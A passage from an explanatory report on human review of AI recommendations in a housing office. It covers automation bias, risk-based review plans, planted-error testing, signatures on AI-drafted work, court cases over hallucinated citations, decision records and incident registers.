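Another option is to have the model argue both sides. In *Confirmation bias*, a second group saw arguments for each of the two possible answers. They were no more accurate overall than the other group, but they did better on questions the model got wrong. That improvement came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, the method presumably also makes people doubt some of the model's correct answers. The housing office might accept this for refusals, because wasting half an hour of a caseworker's time is less serious than risking an applicant's home by trusting a wrong answer.

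Highlighting likely errors in an output helps only if the highlights are in the right places. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested this with 30 programmers who were correcting code written by a language model. Highlighting the fragments the model had found least probable gave no benefit. Highlighting the fragments that a separate model predicted a programmer would edit helped the programmers work faster and make more precise corrections. A word the model finds improbable is often unusual rather than wrong. A housing office could get better highlights by recording which statements its caseworkers correct, but it would need many corrections first. Highlights could also draw attention away from errors in the unmarked text, and they can't mark a missing document, such as a letter.

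Even a little extra effort can also discourage reviewers from correcting an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Many office systems require only one click to accept a recommendation but a full paragraph to reject it. The housing office could ask for one sentence of evidence whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the recommendation.

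Direct evidence that removing time pressure improves review is limited. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, automation bias occurred about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, though experts who followed wrong advice under time pressure ended up further from the truth. The numbers were too small for the researchers to run the statistical tests they had planned. The experts also had the whole sample in front of them whether or not they were hurried. A caseworker who has 18 minutes to review a file that takes half an hour to read must leave some of it unread, which is a more basic problem than hurried judgement.

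### Reviewing everything, a sample or the riskiest cases

Suppose that caseworkers spend 12 minutes on each check, comparing the summary with the intake list and opening the documents that bear on the recommendation. A thousand checks a month then take 200 of the 300 hours that the target of 25 files a day allows for all work on the applications. If the caseworkers catch 30 of the 50 wrong refusals each month, 20 still go out. That makes 240 a year, compared with 600 if caseworkers accepted every recommendation.

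Those 200 hours are poorly distributed. The 570 applications that the model did not recommend refusing take up 114 hours and include none of the wrong refusals. They still need some checking, because a wrong approval may mean that a family is offered too few bedrooms or that a flat goes to someone who does not qualify while others wait. But the check could be shorter, and the office could spend the time saved on the refusals that would do the most damage.

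The table compares four plans, assuming that a 12-minute check catches 60% of wrong refusals and a half-hour reading catches 80%. Under the risk-based plan, caseworkers read the 150 riskiest refusals in full, spend 12 minutes on each of the other 280 refusals and spend five minutes on each of the 570 remaining applications. The comparison also assumes that the 150 riskiest refusals contain half of the 50 errors.

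| Plan | Hours a month | Wrong refusals caught | Wrong refusals sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes on every application | 200 | 30 | 20 |
| 12 minutes on a random fifth | 40 | 6 | 44 |
| More time for riskier cases | 179 | 35 | 15 |
| Half an hour on every application | 500 | 40 | 10 |

The risk-based plan works better than the uniform 12-minute check and takes less time, but only if the office can tell which cases are risky. It should judge this from the intake list, which a clerk compiled without the model, rather than from the model's summary. A summary that leaves out the doctor's letter would place the woman among the simple cases. A file could get a full reading if it involves medical documents, children, handwritten evidence, a threat to emergency accommodation, or a type of document that the model has recently mishandled. Caseworkers should also fully read a few randomly chosen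 refusals from the lower-risk group to find out whether the sorting misses errors.

The casework manager can use random sampling to estimate how often the model is wrong, but on its own it is a poor way to protect applicants. Under the second plan, 800 applicants a month would get a decision that nobody had checked. If the office issued those decisions without any other human involvement, they would be solely automated under the GDPR, even if staff carefully reviewed the other 200.

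### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The office can count the errors its caseworkers catch in ordinary work, but not the ones they miss. It can estimate the proportion they miss by planting errors. The digital manager takes closed files with a known correct result, pairs them with faulty summaries or recommendations, and mixes them into the caseworkers' normal queue. The system must stop any resulting letter from being sent. Airport security uses the same method, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

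If the office plants 20 errors and the caseworkers catch 12, the estimated catch rate is 60%. Chance has a large effect on so small a test. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from about 39% to 78%. Reviewers could therefore be missing between 11 and 31 of the 50 wrong refusals each month. If the office repeated the test for five months and caught 60 errors out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 69%. The office should not use the results to rank individual caseworkers, because one who catches three errors out of five has an interval from 23% to 88%, which would barely distinguish the best reviewer from the worst.

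The interval also applies only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Suppose that ten of the 20 are false statements and ten are omissions, and that caseworkers catch nine of the false statements but only three of the omissions, which still totals 12. At those rates, if 40 of the model's 50 real errors are omissions, caseworkers would catch about 21 of the 50, or 42%. The office should therefore base its planted errors on mistakes from past appeals and report the results for each type separately.

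Some of the planted files should contain no error, because otherwise a caseworker could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Staff should know that the tests take place, but not which files are tests. If a caseworker scores low, the casework manager should first look at whether time, training or the screen is the cause.

### Why the override rate is not enough

Many offices already record the override rate because it takes no extra work to collect. A rate of zero over thousands of varied cases should prompt questions, but a rate that looks healthy is little proof that reviewers are catching errors. For example, two teams could each receive the same 430 recommended refusals, 50 of them wrong, and each change 30, an override rate of 7%. The first team changes only wrong recommendations and lets 20 through. The second hardly reads the files and changes 30 at random. It would typically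 correct only three or four of the wrong ones, send out 46 or 47 wrong refusals, and approve 26 or 27 people whom it should have refused.

Changes in the override rate over time are just as ambiguous. A fall from 7% to 3% could mean that the model has improved or that caseworkers have stopped checking. Planted errors help to separate the two explanations. If caseworkers still catch 60% of planted errors while the override rate falls, the model has probably improved. If both rates fall, caseworkers are probably checking less. Records of which documents they opened, and for how long, can support either explanation, although opening a document does not prove that they read it.

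The office should never set a target for overrides. A caseworker who needs two more by Friday can change two borderline cases to meet it, and the override count will then reflect the target rather than her judgment.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules like those above can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use such tools. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, and that the policies make flawed systems appear safe. An agency can cite human oversight to justify a tool it could not otherwise justify, then blame the person overseeing it when the tool fails.

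Green proposes moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Other scholars accept that oversight often fails but think it can be repaired. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a human overseer is effective when she has enough power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. On this view, a failure suggests that one of these conditions is missing and that the organisation can supply it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this view some support by noting that automation bias appears to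 vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their work.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A human may also be there to give reasons, treat the applicant with dignity, slow down a drastic step or answer for the result. A caseworker who caught few errors could still do some of this, though it would be little comfort to someone she had wrongly refused. An office that relies on one of these other purposes should not tell applicants that a human has checked the decision for mistakes.

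Green's criticism is strongest against rules that require human review regardless of what the review achieves. It applies to SB 947, because a reviewer with two minutes and only the machine's own data may satisfy the requirement to corroborate. It is weaker against an office that tests its reviewers and acts on the results, which is close to what Green recommends. Before introducing the model, the housing office can test what share of planted errors its reviewers catch. The head of housing can decide in advance how low that share would have to be for the office to switch off the recommendations.

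To set that rate, the head of housing needs to know how many mistakes caseworkers make without the model. Suppose reviewers catch most of the model's errors but miss 20 wrongful refusals a month. The service has got worse if caseworkers wrongly refused 15 people a month when they read every file themselves, but it has improved if they wrongly refused 40.

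## Signing for AI-drafted work

In the housing office, a caseworker checks the model's output and decides the application, and the casework manager signs the letter. The manager is the attestor, the person who signs a statement that the work is correct or properly checked, and who answers for that statement. A reviewer who misses an error has checked poorly, but an attestor who signs a letter containing that error has told someone something false, which they may act on. The woman whose summary omitted her doctor's letter might give up her claim because a manager has confirmed in writing that she sent no medical evidence.

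One person can both check a draft and sign it, like a doctor who reads a note before signing it. In the housing office, the manager signs drafts that somebody else has checked, and so vouches for that person's checking.

### Four statements behind a signature

| The signer states that | Example | False if | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI contributed | "A language model drafted this letter" | No model drafted it | Whether anyone checked the draft |
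| Someone made particular checks | "I compared this letter with the list of documents you sent" | She made no such comparison | Whether the check caught every error |
| The content is true | "The facts in this letter are correct" | Any of the facts is wrong | Whether she checked or was lucky |
| The judgement is the signer's own | "I have considered your case and refuse your application" | She never weighed the case | Whether she had the facts right |

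One declaration can combine several of these statements. In his essay on AI and responsibility, Walton disclosed that models from three companies had helped him search, draft and revise. He also said that he had verified every claim, quotation and citation against primary sources, and that he was "answerable for the final form". This covers the first, second and fourth statements and implies the third. When a manager signs a refusal letter without a declaration, the applicant has to guess which of the four the manager meant.

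### Lawyers and invented citations

In the United States, the law defines what it means to sign a court filing. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signer represents, among other things, that existing law or a non-frivolous argument supports the filing, as the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) explained in a letter to the Senate. The rule also requires a reasonable inquiry first, so the signer attests both to having checked the filing and to its content.

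*Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, showed how AI could make such a signature false. Two lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court challenged them, they stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, partly for refusing to correct the record, according to Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

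Some courts now require a more explicit statement. Esquire Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings* reproduces a certificate from Broward County in which signers disclose that they used generative AI and confirm that they independently verified every citation and any text the AI drafted. Florida's Supreme Court has since adopted a statewide rule under which filers verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The National Law Review notes that the rule also binds people who represent themselves.

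A lawyer can sign a certificate without doing the work it describes. *Lawyers' Bar Journal Article Discussing Their AI Hallucination Errors* recounts a federal case in which a lawyer certified that he had followed an order requiring a lawyer or paralegal to check every citation. He had not, and his brief cited cases that did not exist. Using software may not satisfy such an order either. *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (Berman, 2026) describes a North Carolina federal court that refused to treat a cite-checking program as equivalent to verification by a person.

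Confirming that a case exists is also not enough if the lawyer misdescribes it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts *Leiske v. Kidd*, a 2026 dispute in Delaware in which opposing lawyers complained of fabricated quotations in a brief. The next day, the lawyer responsible filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions in place. In an order quoted in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the federal appeals court for the western United States said that a competent lawyer who has checked that the citations are real "must also read and reason".

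Courts differ in how they treat people who sign work they barely saw. In another Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them $3,000. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. In Mississippi, a judge ordered all four lawyers who had signed filings with invented cases, including local counsel, to explain why she should not sanction them, FindLaw reports.

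### Judges who withdrew their own orders

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges issued orders that misquoted state law, referred to people who were not in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Both judges withdrew the orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out the mistakes.

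In New Jersey, a law-school intern used ChatGPT for research without permission. The judge, Neals (2025), wrote that he had previously given his ban on generative AI as a spoken instruction and had since put it in writing. In Mississippi, a law clerk used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft an order. The judge, Wingate (2025), attributed the errors to "a lapse in human oversight". A second clerk now reviews every draft independently, and staff attach printed copies of all the cases it cites.

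Both judges explained that an early draft had reached the public record without their usual review, but neither said whether he had read it first. An order issued under a judge's name presents its reasoning as the judge's own, which is the fourth statement in the table. If nobody senior had read these drafts, that statement was false, regardless of what software the intern and clerk had used. Written policies and extra reviewers address how drafts are checked, but an office can adopt both and still put a judge's name on something the judge has not considered.

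Under the federal courts' interim guidance, issued in July 2025, both the people who use AI and those who approve its use are accountable for all work done with its help.

### Consultants, police officers and doctors

Consulting firms usually answer to a client under a contract. In 2025 Deloitte Australia delivered a report, worth about A$440,000, on the computer system that penalises Australian jobseekers who miss their obligations. An academic at the University of Sydney found that it cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of a generative model, and repaid the final instalment of its fee. The client, a government department, said that the findings and recommendations had not changed, but it had also paid for evidence it could trust. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) describes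 a similar problem at another consulting firm, where a KPMG publication contained many AI hallucinations.

California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, defines what an officer's signature means on an official police report written wholly or partly with AI. The officer must sign to verify that he or she reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. The report must name the AI program and state prominently that AI helped write it. The police agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which video or audio recordings the AI used.

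Keeping the AI's first draft lets others check whether the officer who signed the report corrected the draft's mistakes. Suppose the draft and the signed report both put a suspect in a blue car, but the video shows a green one. A defence lawyer can use the draft to show that the officer kept the model's mistake. But an officer who reads a fluent account before recalling the events may come to remember them as the draft describes them, and keeping the draft would not reveal that.

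An English case shows that a signer cannot adopt every AI draft. A police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for a "tear-jerking" personal statement that would secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but declared that "no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement" in this way, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The statement was supposed to express the family's experience rather than the officer's aims, so checking the facts would not have fixed it.

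Doctors sign notes that AI tools draft from recordings of consultations. Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from such notes. They found 1.47% of the sentences unsupported by the consultation, and judged 44% of those serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The notes also omitted 3.45% of the material in the transcripts. If errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance (1 − 0.9853³⁰) of containing at least one unsupported sentence. The models tested are now old, so current rates are probably lower.

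A doctor who signs soon after the consultation can compare the note with what she remembers, and a police officer was usually at the scene. The casework manager, however, never met the applicant. She knows the case only from documents and from accounts of them, one written by a model and the rest by other people.

### Whether signature duties and sanctions reduce errors

The number of new cases in Charlotin's database has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, with more than five weeks left. This decline is consistent with courts' warnings and fines working.

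But the latest counts are incomplete. The database held 712 decisions on 29 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting the 2026 cases from the current total leaves about 940 from earlier years, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions after that date, an increase of about a third. The third quarter's count would need to grow by only 23% to match the first quarter's present count. A court may also issue its decision months after the filing.

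Even if the decline is real, it could have several causes. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, but *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models. The newest model mentioned there, GPT-5.1, dates from late 2025, so models may have improved since. Judges may also have stopped writing about minor incidents, or lawyers may be making subtler mistakes that nobody notices.

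Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants wrote with AI, so the database cannot give an error rate. If use doubled while the number of cases stayed level, the rate would have halved. The database also omits errors that no court noticed. For comparison, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers. It conservatively estimates that 146,932 citations were invented in 2025 alone, and finds that moderators and journals caught only a fraction of such errors.

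Professional sanctions also cannot reach most of the people involved, because they have no licence to lose. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gives an April 2026 count that attributes 803 of 1,345 incidents to people representing themselves, 509 to lawyers and 16 to judges. In the UK, barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) attributes 64 of its 100 entries to people representing themselves and 18 to lawyers, although Lee warns that some entries are only suspected AI errors. This suggests a rough test. If cases fell only among lawyers, professional sanctions would be a plausible cause, whereas a similar fall in both groups would point to better software.

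Some judges think light penalties have failed. In a 2025 order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that a sanction must make the misuse of AI unprofitable. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* objects that the errors did not misstate the underlying law or seriously harm the other side, and that the court should have looked more closely at each lawyer's role. The lawyers' firm already had written AI policies and an AI committee, but neither prevented the flawed filing.

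Deterrence also depends on how likely punishment is, and courts are inconsistent. Their responses range from warnings to fines of nearly $60,000, according to the National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026). A few lawyers have kept citing invented cases despite direct warnings. Ward and Smith's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* describes *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue*, in which a lawyer cited invented cases even in his response to an order about such citations.

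Courts could instead check citations themselves when a filing arrives. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explore this in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* Software can easily check whether a cited case exists, and it would catch careless filers whether or not they feared a fine. It would help less with real cases that a lawyer has misdescribed, which a person would still need to read.

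A court could test whether signatures work by randomly sampling filings from before and after it introduces a certificate, checking every citation, and comparing the change with that in a neighbouring court that had no certificate. Without such a study, the evidence supports sanctions as a way to hold people to account after an error, but there is little evidence on whether sanctions prevent errors.

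### Who ends up with the blame

The earlier worry about the accountability map is stronger here, because a signature identifies someone to blame. Madeleine Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone from studies of accidents, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a control panel light showed that a valve had received the command to close, but the valve was stuck open. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot returned control to the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude. Public accounts of both accidents stressed human error. Elish argues that control had spread across designers, managers and machines but ideas about blame had not changed, so people blamed the nearest human and the wider system kept its reputation.

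Walton agrees about who gets blamed but describes a different failure. Elish's operators had too little control, whereas his recruiter had enough control but never exercised her own judgement. He calls the missing act authorship, which requires someone to choose the system's ends, set the standard that its outputs must meet, verify them, decide to act on them and stand behind the final form. Being able to endorse the result on request is not enough. In his view, blame "runs downhill" to the most replaceable person, and if the recruiter is fired, her successor inherits the same unexamined ranking.

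Most of the sanctioned lawyers are poor examples of a crumple zone, because they chose to use the tool, could have looked up the cases, and had the power not to file. Rudy Renfer, a federal prosecutor in North Carolina, had 17 years' experience in his office when he filed a brief with invented quotations. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court found that he had cited page 296 of an opinion that ended on page 295. He lost his job, and the judge publicly reprimanded him. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing* reports that the judge had also ordered senior leaders to explain why the whole office should not share responsibility.

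Elish's account fits the judges' cases better. Neals described the intern's breach of policy at length and took action over the intern's conduct. The intern presumably did not control whether an unreviewed draft entered the public record, and the policy had never been written down. Still, both judges accepted that their own procedures had failed, and changed them.

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the court spared the law firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. He chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, so he had some power. The same reasoning could be unfair to a junior employee, because an organisation might protect itself with a policy and a training course while leaving no time to follow either. A false signature can also harm the people who rely on it more than the person who signed. In *Flycatcher*, the court entered judgment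 against the client, who had not signed the filings.

Walton's argument is hard to use as a rule for blame, because if only people who did the evaluative work can fairly answer for a decision, a lawyer could escape blame by never reading the cases. Courts instead punish lawyers for failing to read them. Both positions can hold if blame depends on whether the signer had the duty, time, evidence and authority to do the work. A lawyer who had all four and skipped the reading is fairly to blame, but a casework manager who must sign 19 letters a day without access to the files is not, and whoever gave her that task should answer for it.

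### A weak and a strong attestation

The housing office might first put this at the foot of its refusal letters:

> This letter was prepared with the assistance of AI and has been reviewed in line with our quality standards. Housing Team

A stronger version, for an applicant who sent 11 documents, has two signers because two people did different work:

> A language model summarised your file, recommended refusal and drafted this letter.
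>
> I read all 11 documents you sent. The one that most supports your application is your doctor's letter of 3 March. I decided to refuse for the reasons given above, and I can explain that decision to you. [Name], caseworker, 2 July
>
> I compared this letter with our list of the documents you sent and opened those that bear on the reasons. To the best of my knowledge, the facts in it are correct. I can withdraw the letter if they are not. [Name], casework manager, 3 July

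| Difference | Weak version | Strong version | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's part | "Assistance" could mean spelling or the whole recommendation | Names the three things the model did | The applicant knows where an error could have started |
| The checks | "Reviewed", by nobody in particular and against unnamed standards | Says who read or compared what, and when | The office can compare the statement with its logs |
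| The facts | Makes no claim about them | Manager vouches for them to the best of her knowledge | A wrong fact is a reason to reopen the letter |
| The judgement | Belongs to no one | Caseworker adopts it and offers to explain it | The applicant can question the person who decided |
| Power to act | None stated | Manager can withdraw the letter | A complaint reaches someone who can act on it |

The phrase "to the best of my knowledge" is fair because the manager cannot guarantee that an employer's letter or a bank statement is genuine. It would be an excuse if she had made no checks, so the sentence about checking comes first.

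Naming the document that most favours the applicant is the hardest part to fake, because a caseworker who had read only the summary could not name a doctor's letter that the summary left out. In the case of the woman with the damp flat, the document count would not have matched either, and the manager would have found the doctor's letter on the intake list. Neither the caseworker nor the manager could honestly have signed a letter saying that she sent no medical evidence.

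The wording loses its value if software fills it in. The caseworker herself should type the number of documents and choose the strongest one, and the casework manager should compare a few signed letters each month with the record of which files staff opened. Both signers also need a way to refuse to sign without penalty.

The model recommends 430 refusals each month. If caseworkers caught 30 of the wrong ones, about 400 would reach the manager. At six minutes a letter, her checks would take 40 hours a month, or nearly two hours every working day. If she does not have that time, she should leave the letters unsigned, and the head of housing, who is responsible for workload on the accountability map, has to find more staff or accept that refusals will go out later.

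## Keeping decision records and an incident register

The casework manager signs the woman's refusal in July, and the woman appeals in September. By then the caseworker has handled about a thousand other files and is unlikely to remember hers. The appeals officer can find out what went wrong only if the office saved the evidence at the time. The office therefore needs a record of every AI-assisted decision and an incident register listing the failures among them.

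### The record of a single decision

*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes that an organisation store four things with every passage a model generates: the model version, the prompt version, the sources the software retrieved, and any changes a person made. An auditor could then trace a sentence back to its source document and the person who approved it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) extends this record beyond the decision to its effects and any feedback. In the housing office, that means adding the result of an appeal to the original record.

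| Field | What the office saves | What it helps the appeals officer find out |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | The intake list and the exact files the software gave the model | Whether the doctor's letter reached the model |
| Prompt and settings | The office's template, the vendor's instruction version and the randomness setting | Whether an instruction caused the omission |
| Model version | The supplier's version number and installation date | Whether other applicants had the same version |
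| Raw output | The summary, recommendation and draft letter before anyone edited them | What the caseworker saw |
| Edits and reasons | Her changes, and a sentence of evidence for accepting or rejecting the recommendation | Whether she exercised judgement |
| Signers | The caseworker and the manager, with the statement each signed | Who can explain the decision |
| Times | When the output appeared, when staff opened each document and when they decided | Whether anyone had time to read the file |
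| Final outcome | The letter sent and any later appeal result | Whether the decision stood |

If the caseworker corrects the summary in the same text box, the model's raw output is lost, and nobody can later separate the model's mistakes from hers. If the vendor refuses to reveal its hidden instructions to the model, the office can save the version number of those instructions and require the vendor by contract to keep the text.

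Moghaddam would also have software check the output before it enters the record. Every claim would have to cite evidence or be labelled as an assumption that a person must approve. The sentence "she supplied no medical evidence" has no document to cite, so the software would flag it for the caseworker. But a summary that never mentions medical evidence would pass, because it makes no claim about it. A further rule requiring each type of decision to cover certain steps could catch the omission if medical need were one of them. Moghaddam supports the design with worked examples, not a trial with caseworkers, so its effect on errors is unknown.

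Buscemi and colleagues include tamper-evident logs among their checks on human oversight. One common method gives each record a short code, *hₙ* = *H*(*rₙ*, *hₙ₋₁*), where *rₙ* is the record, *hₙ₋₁* is the previous record's code and *H* is a function that turns any text into a code. Changing a word in an old record changes its code and every code after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the codes to hide a change, so the office should send the latest code to its auditor each day. The codes help to detect later changes to a record, but not false information in the original.

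### Why the office must keep the output itself

An office that keeps only the file and the model version can't reliably reproduce the original output if someone appeals, because the software usually picks words partly at random. Switching that randomness off does not always help. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same request 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers.

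The answers differed because of rounding. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model performs a huge number of such additions, and their order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the text builds on that word. When the researchers fixed the order of the calculations, all 1,000 answers matched. An office that buys its model through a vendor can rarely fix the order. Even if it could, it would also need the same model, hidden instructions and documents to reproduce an answer, and the supplier may have retired that model by the time of the appeal.

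Re-running the model is still useful for studying a pattern. If the digital manager runs the woman's file 100 times through the June version and 40 summaries omit the letter, he has good evidence of a fault in that version. But these runs cannot show him what the caseworker read in July. Asking the model why it left the letter out won't show him either, because the model will write a new explanation.

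### How long to keep the records

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones these and other duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits. It also gives public authorities and their suppliers until 2 August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

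Colorado requires a deployer to keep the records "reasonably necessary" to demonstrate compliance for at least three years after each decision. The law gives version identifiers and change logs as examples. It does not list the raw output, but an office that wants to prove its caseworkers decided independently will need it.

Developers must also keep their records for three years, counted from the date they create them. A vendor that documents a version in January 2027 could delete the document in January 2030. If the office used that version for a decision in December 2028, it must keep its own records until December 2031. The office should therefore save a copy of the vendor's documents when it receives them.

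Three years of applications would give the housing office 36,000 records, many with details of illness or family breakdown. The GDPR requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it, but sets no fixed retention period. Detailed logs also let managers watch their staff, which may make caseworkers less willing to spend time on a difficult file.

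The office can reduce the conflict without discarding evidence. It can link each record to documents already in the case file, instead of copying every doctor's letter, and limit who can open the records. Once the legal retention period and the time for claims have passed, it can delete the personal details and keep only the model version, outcome and type of error. It must pause deletion as soon as an appeal or investigation begins. If an applicant asks the office to erase her record, the GDPR lets it keep what it needs for a legal duty or a legal claim, but the chance that data might be useful one day is not a good enough reason to keep it.

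### Incidents, near misses and hazards

The incident register is an internal working document, unlike the public registers in which some governments list their AI systems. Staff need clear definitions to know what belongs in it:

- An **incident** is a failure that contributed to harm or to a wrong decision taking effect, such as the woman's refusal.
- A **near miss** is a failure that someone caught, or that luck stopped, before it took effect. The woman's case would have been a near miss if the manager had found the doctor's letter before signing.
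- A **hazard** is a condition that could plausibly cause an incident, such as an update that nobody has tested.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines incidents and hazards but not near misses, so a near miss would usually count as a hazard. Recording near misses separately helps the office see which safeguards work.

Near misses also outnumber the incidents anyone notices. If caseworkers catch 30 of the model's 50 wrong refusals each month, the office has at least 30 near misses, and the other 20 refusals are incidents that nobody has yet noticed. Writing up those 30 near misses at 20 minutes each would take ten hours a month. Instead, the software can log the case number and type of error whenever a caseworker rejects an output, and the risk manager can open a full entry if a type recurs or could have caused serious harm.

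### Reporting and triage

Triage means a quick first look at a report to decide how urgent it is, whether to pause the model and what evidence to save. The times below are suggestions for the housing office, not legal deadlines.

| Severity | Meaning | Example | First look within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, critical | Someone could soon lose their home or health, or the fault may have harmed many people | The model mixes up two families and recommends ending emergency accommodation | Two hours |
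| 3, serious | A wrong decision that the office may be unable to undo fully | A refusal that ignored a doctor's letter | One working day |
| 2, moderate | A wrong decision that the office can fully undo | A closed application after a letter gave the wrong deadline | Three working days |
| 1, slight | An error with little effect on anyone | A misspelt street name in a summary | One week |

The risk manager should rate a near miss by the harm it would have caused. Otherwise every near miss would look trivial, including one that a caseworker caught by chance minutes before a family would have lost its room.

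The register should take reports from several sources, because each finds different failures. Caseworkers report the errors they notice, so they need a reporting button on the screen where they work. Appeals uncover errors that caseworkers missed, but only where the applicant was able to challenge the result. Appeals officers should have to record whether an AI output contributed to the decision before they can close the appeal form. Audits, including the planted errors and weekly tests, can find omissions that neither staff nor applicants spotted. Suppliers can warn of faults that other customers have found.

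### Finding the cause and closing the entry

"Human error" and "the model hallucinated" describe what happened without explaining it. The risk manager needs to know why the model failed, why the review didn't catch the failure, and why the office didn't find it sooner. If the model left something out, the digital manager can run the same closed files through the old and new versions of the model, using both the old and new templates with each. If the new version omits letters with both templates and the old version omits them with neither, the template is probably not the cause.

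Whoever repairs the system should first save its settings and outputs, since a hurried fix can destroy the evidence. Article 73 of the AI Act similarly requires providers investigating a serious incident to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause.

Each entry needs an owner with the authority to fix the cause. The owner makes the repair, and the risk manager closes the entry only after seeing a test that the old system failed and the repaired one passed. "Staff reminded to take care" is not enough to close an entry, because the next caseworker will still have the same summary and the same 18 minutes.

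### When one case should trigger a look-back

The office should start a look-back review of past decisions when the cause of a failure could have affected other files. A clerk who loses a letter has probably harmed one applicant, but a faulty model version, template or instruction may have affected hundreds. The office should also start a review after a second case of the same type, even if the cause is still unknown, or after the first case if the possible harm is severe.

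Checking a small sample first can mislead. As with the digital manager's weekly test, if 60 summaries contain no omissions, the true rate could still be nearly 5%. At that rate, 360 files with medical documents would produce about 18 omissions. That error rate might be tolerable for misspelt street names but not for missing evidence of disability.

The search should start from the last date the office knows the system worked, not from the first complaint. If the system last passed a test for omissions in March, the search should cover files from March onwards until someone can prove that the fault began later.

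### A complete register entry

In this invented entry, the woman's appeal is one of two that reveal the fault.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and title | 27: Summaries omit notes about disability |
| Type and severity | Incident. Level 3 on 14 September, raised to level 4 on 16 September because many people may be affected |
| Source | Appeals officer, after two appeals with the same omission |
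| What happened | One summary left out a doctor's letter about lung disease. The other left out a therapist's note that the applicant cannot climb stairs. The office refused both applications. |
| System | Summary tool, version 4.2, which the vendor installed on 15 June without notice |
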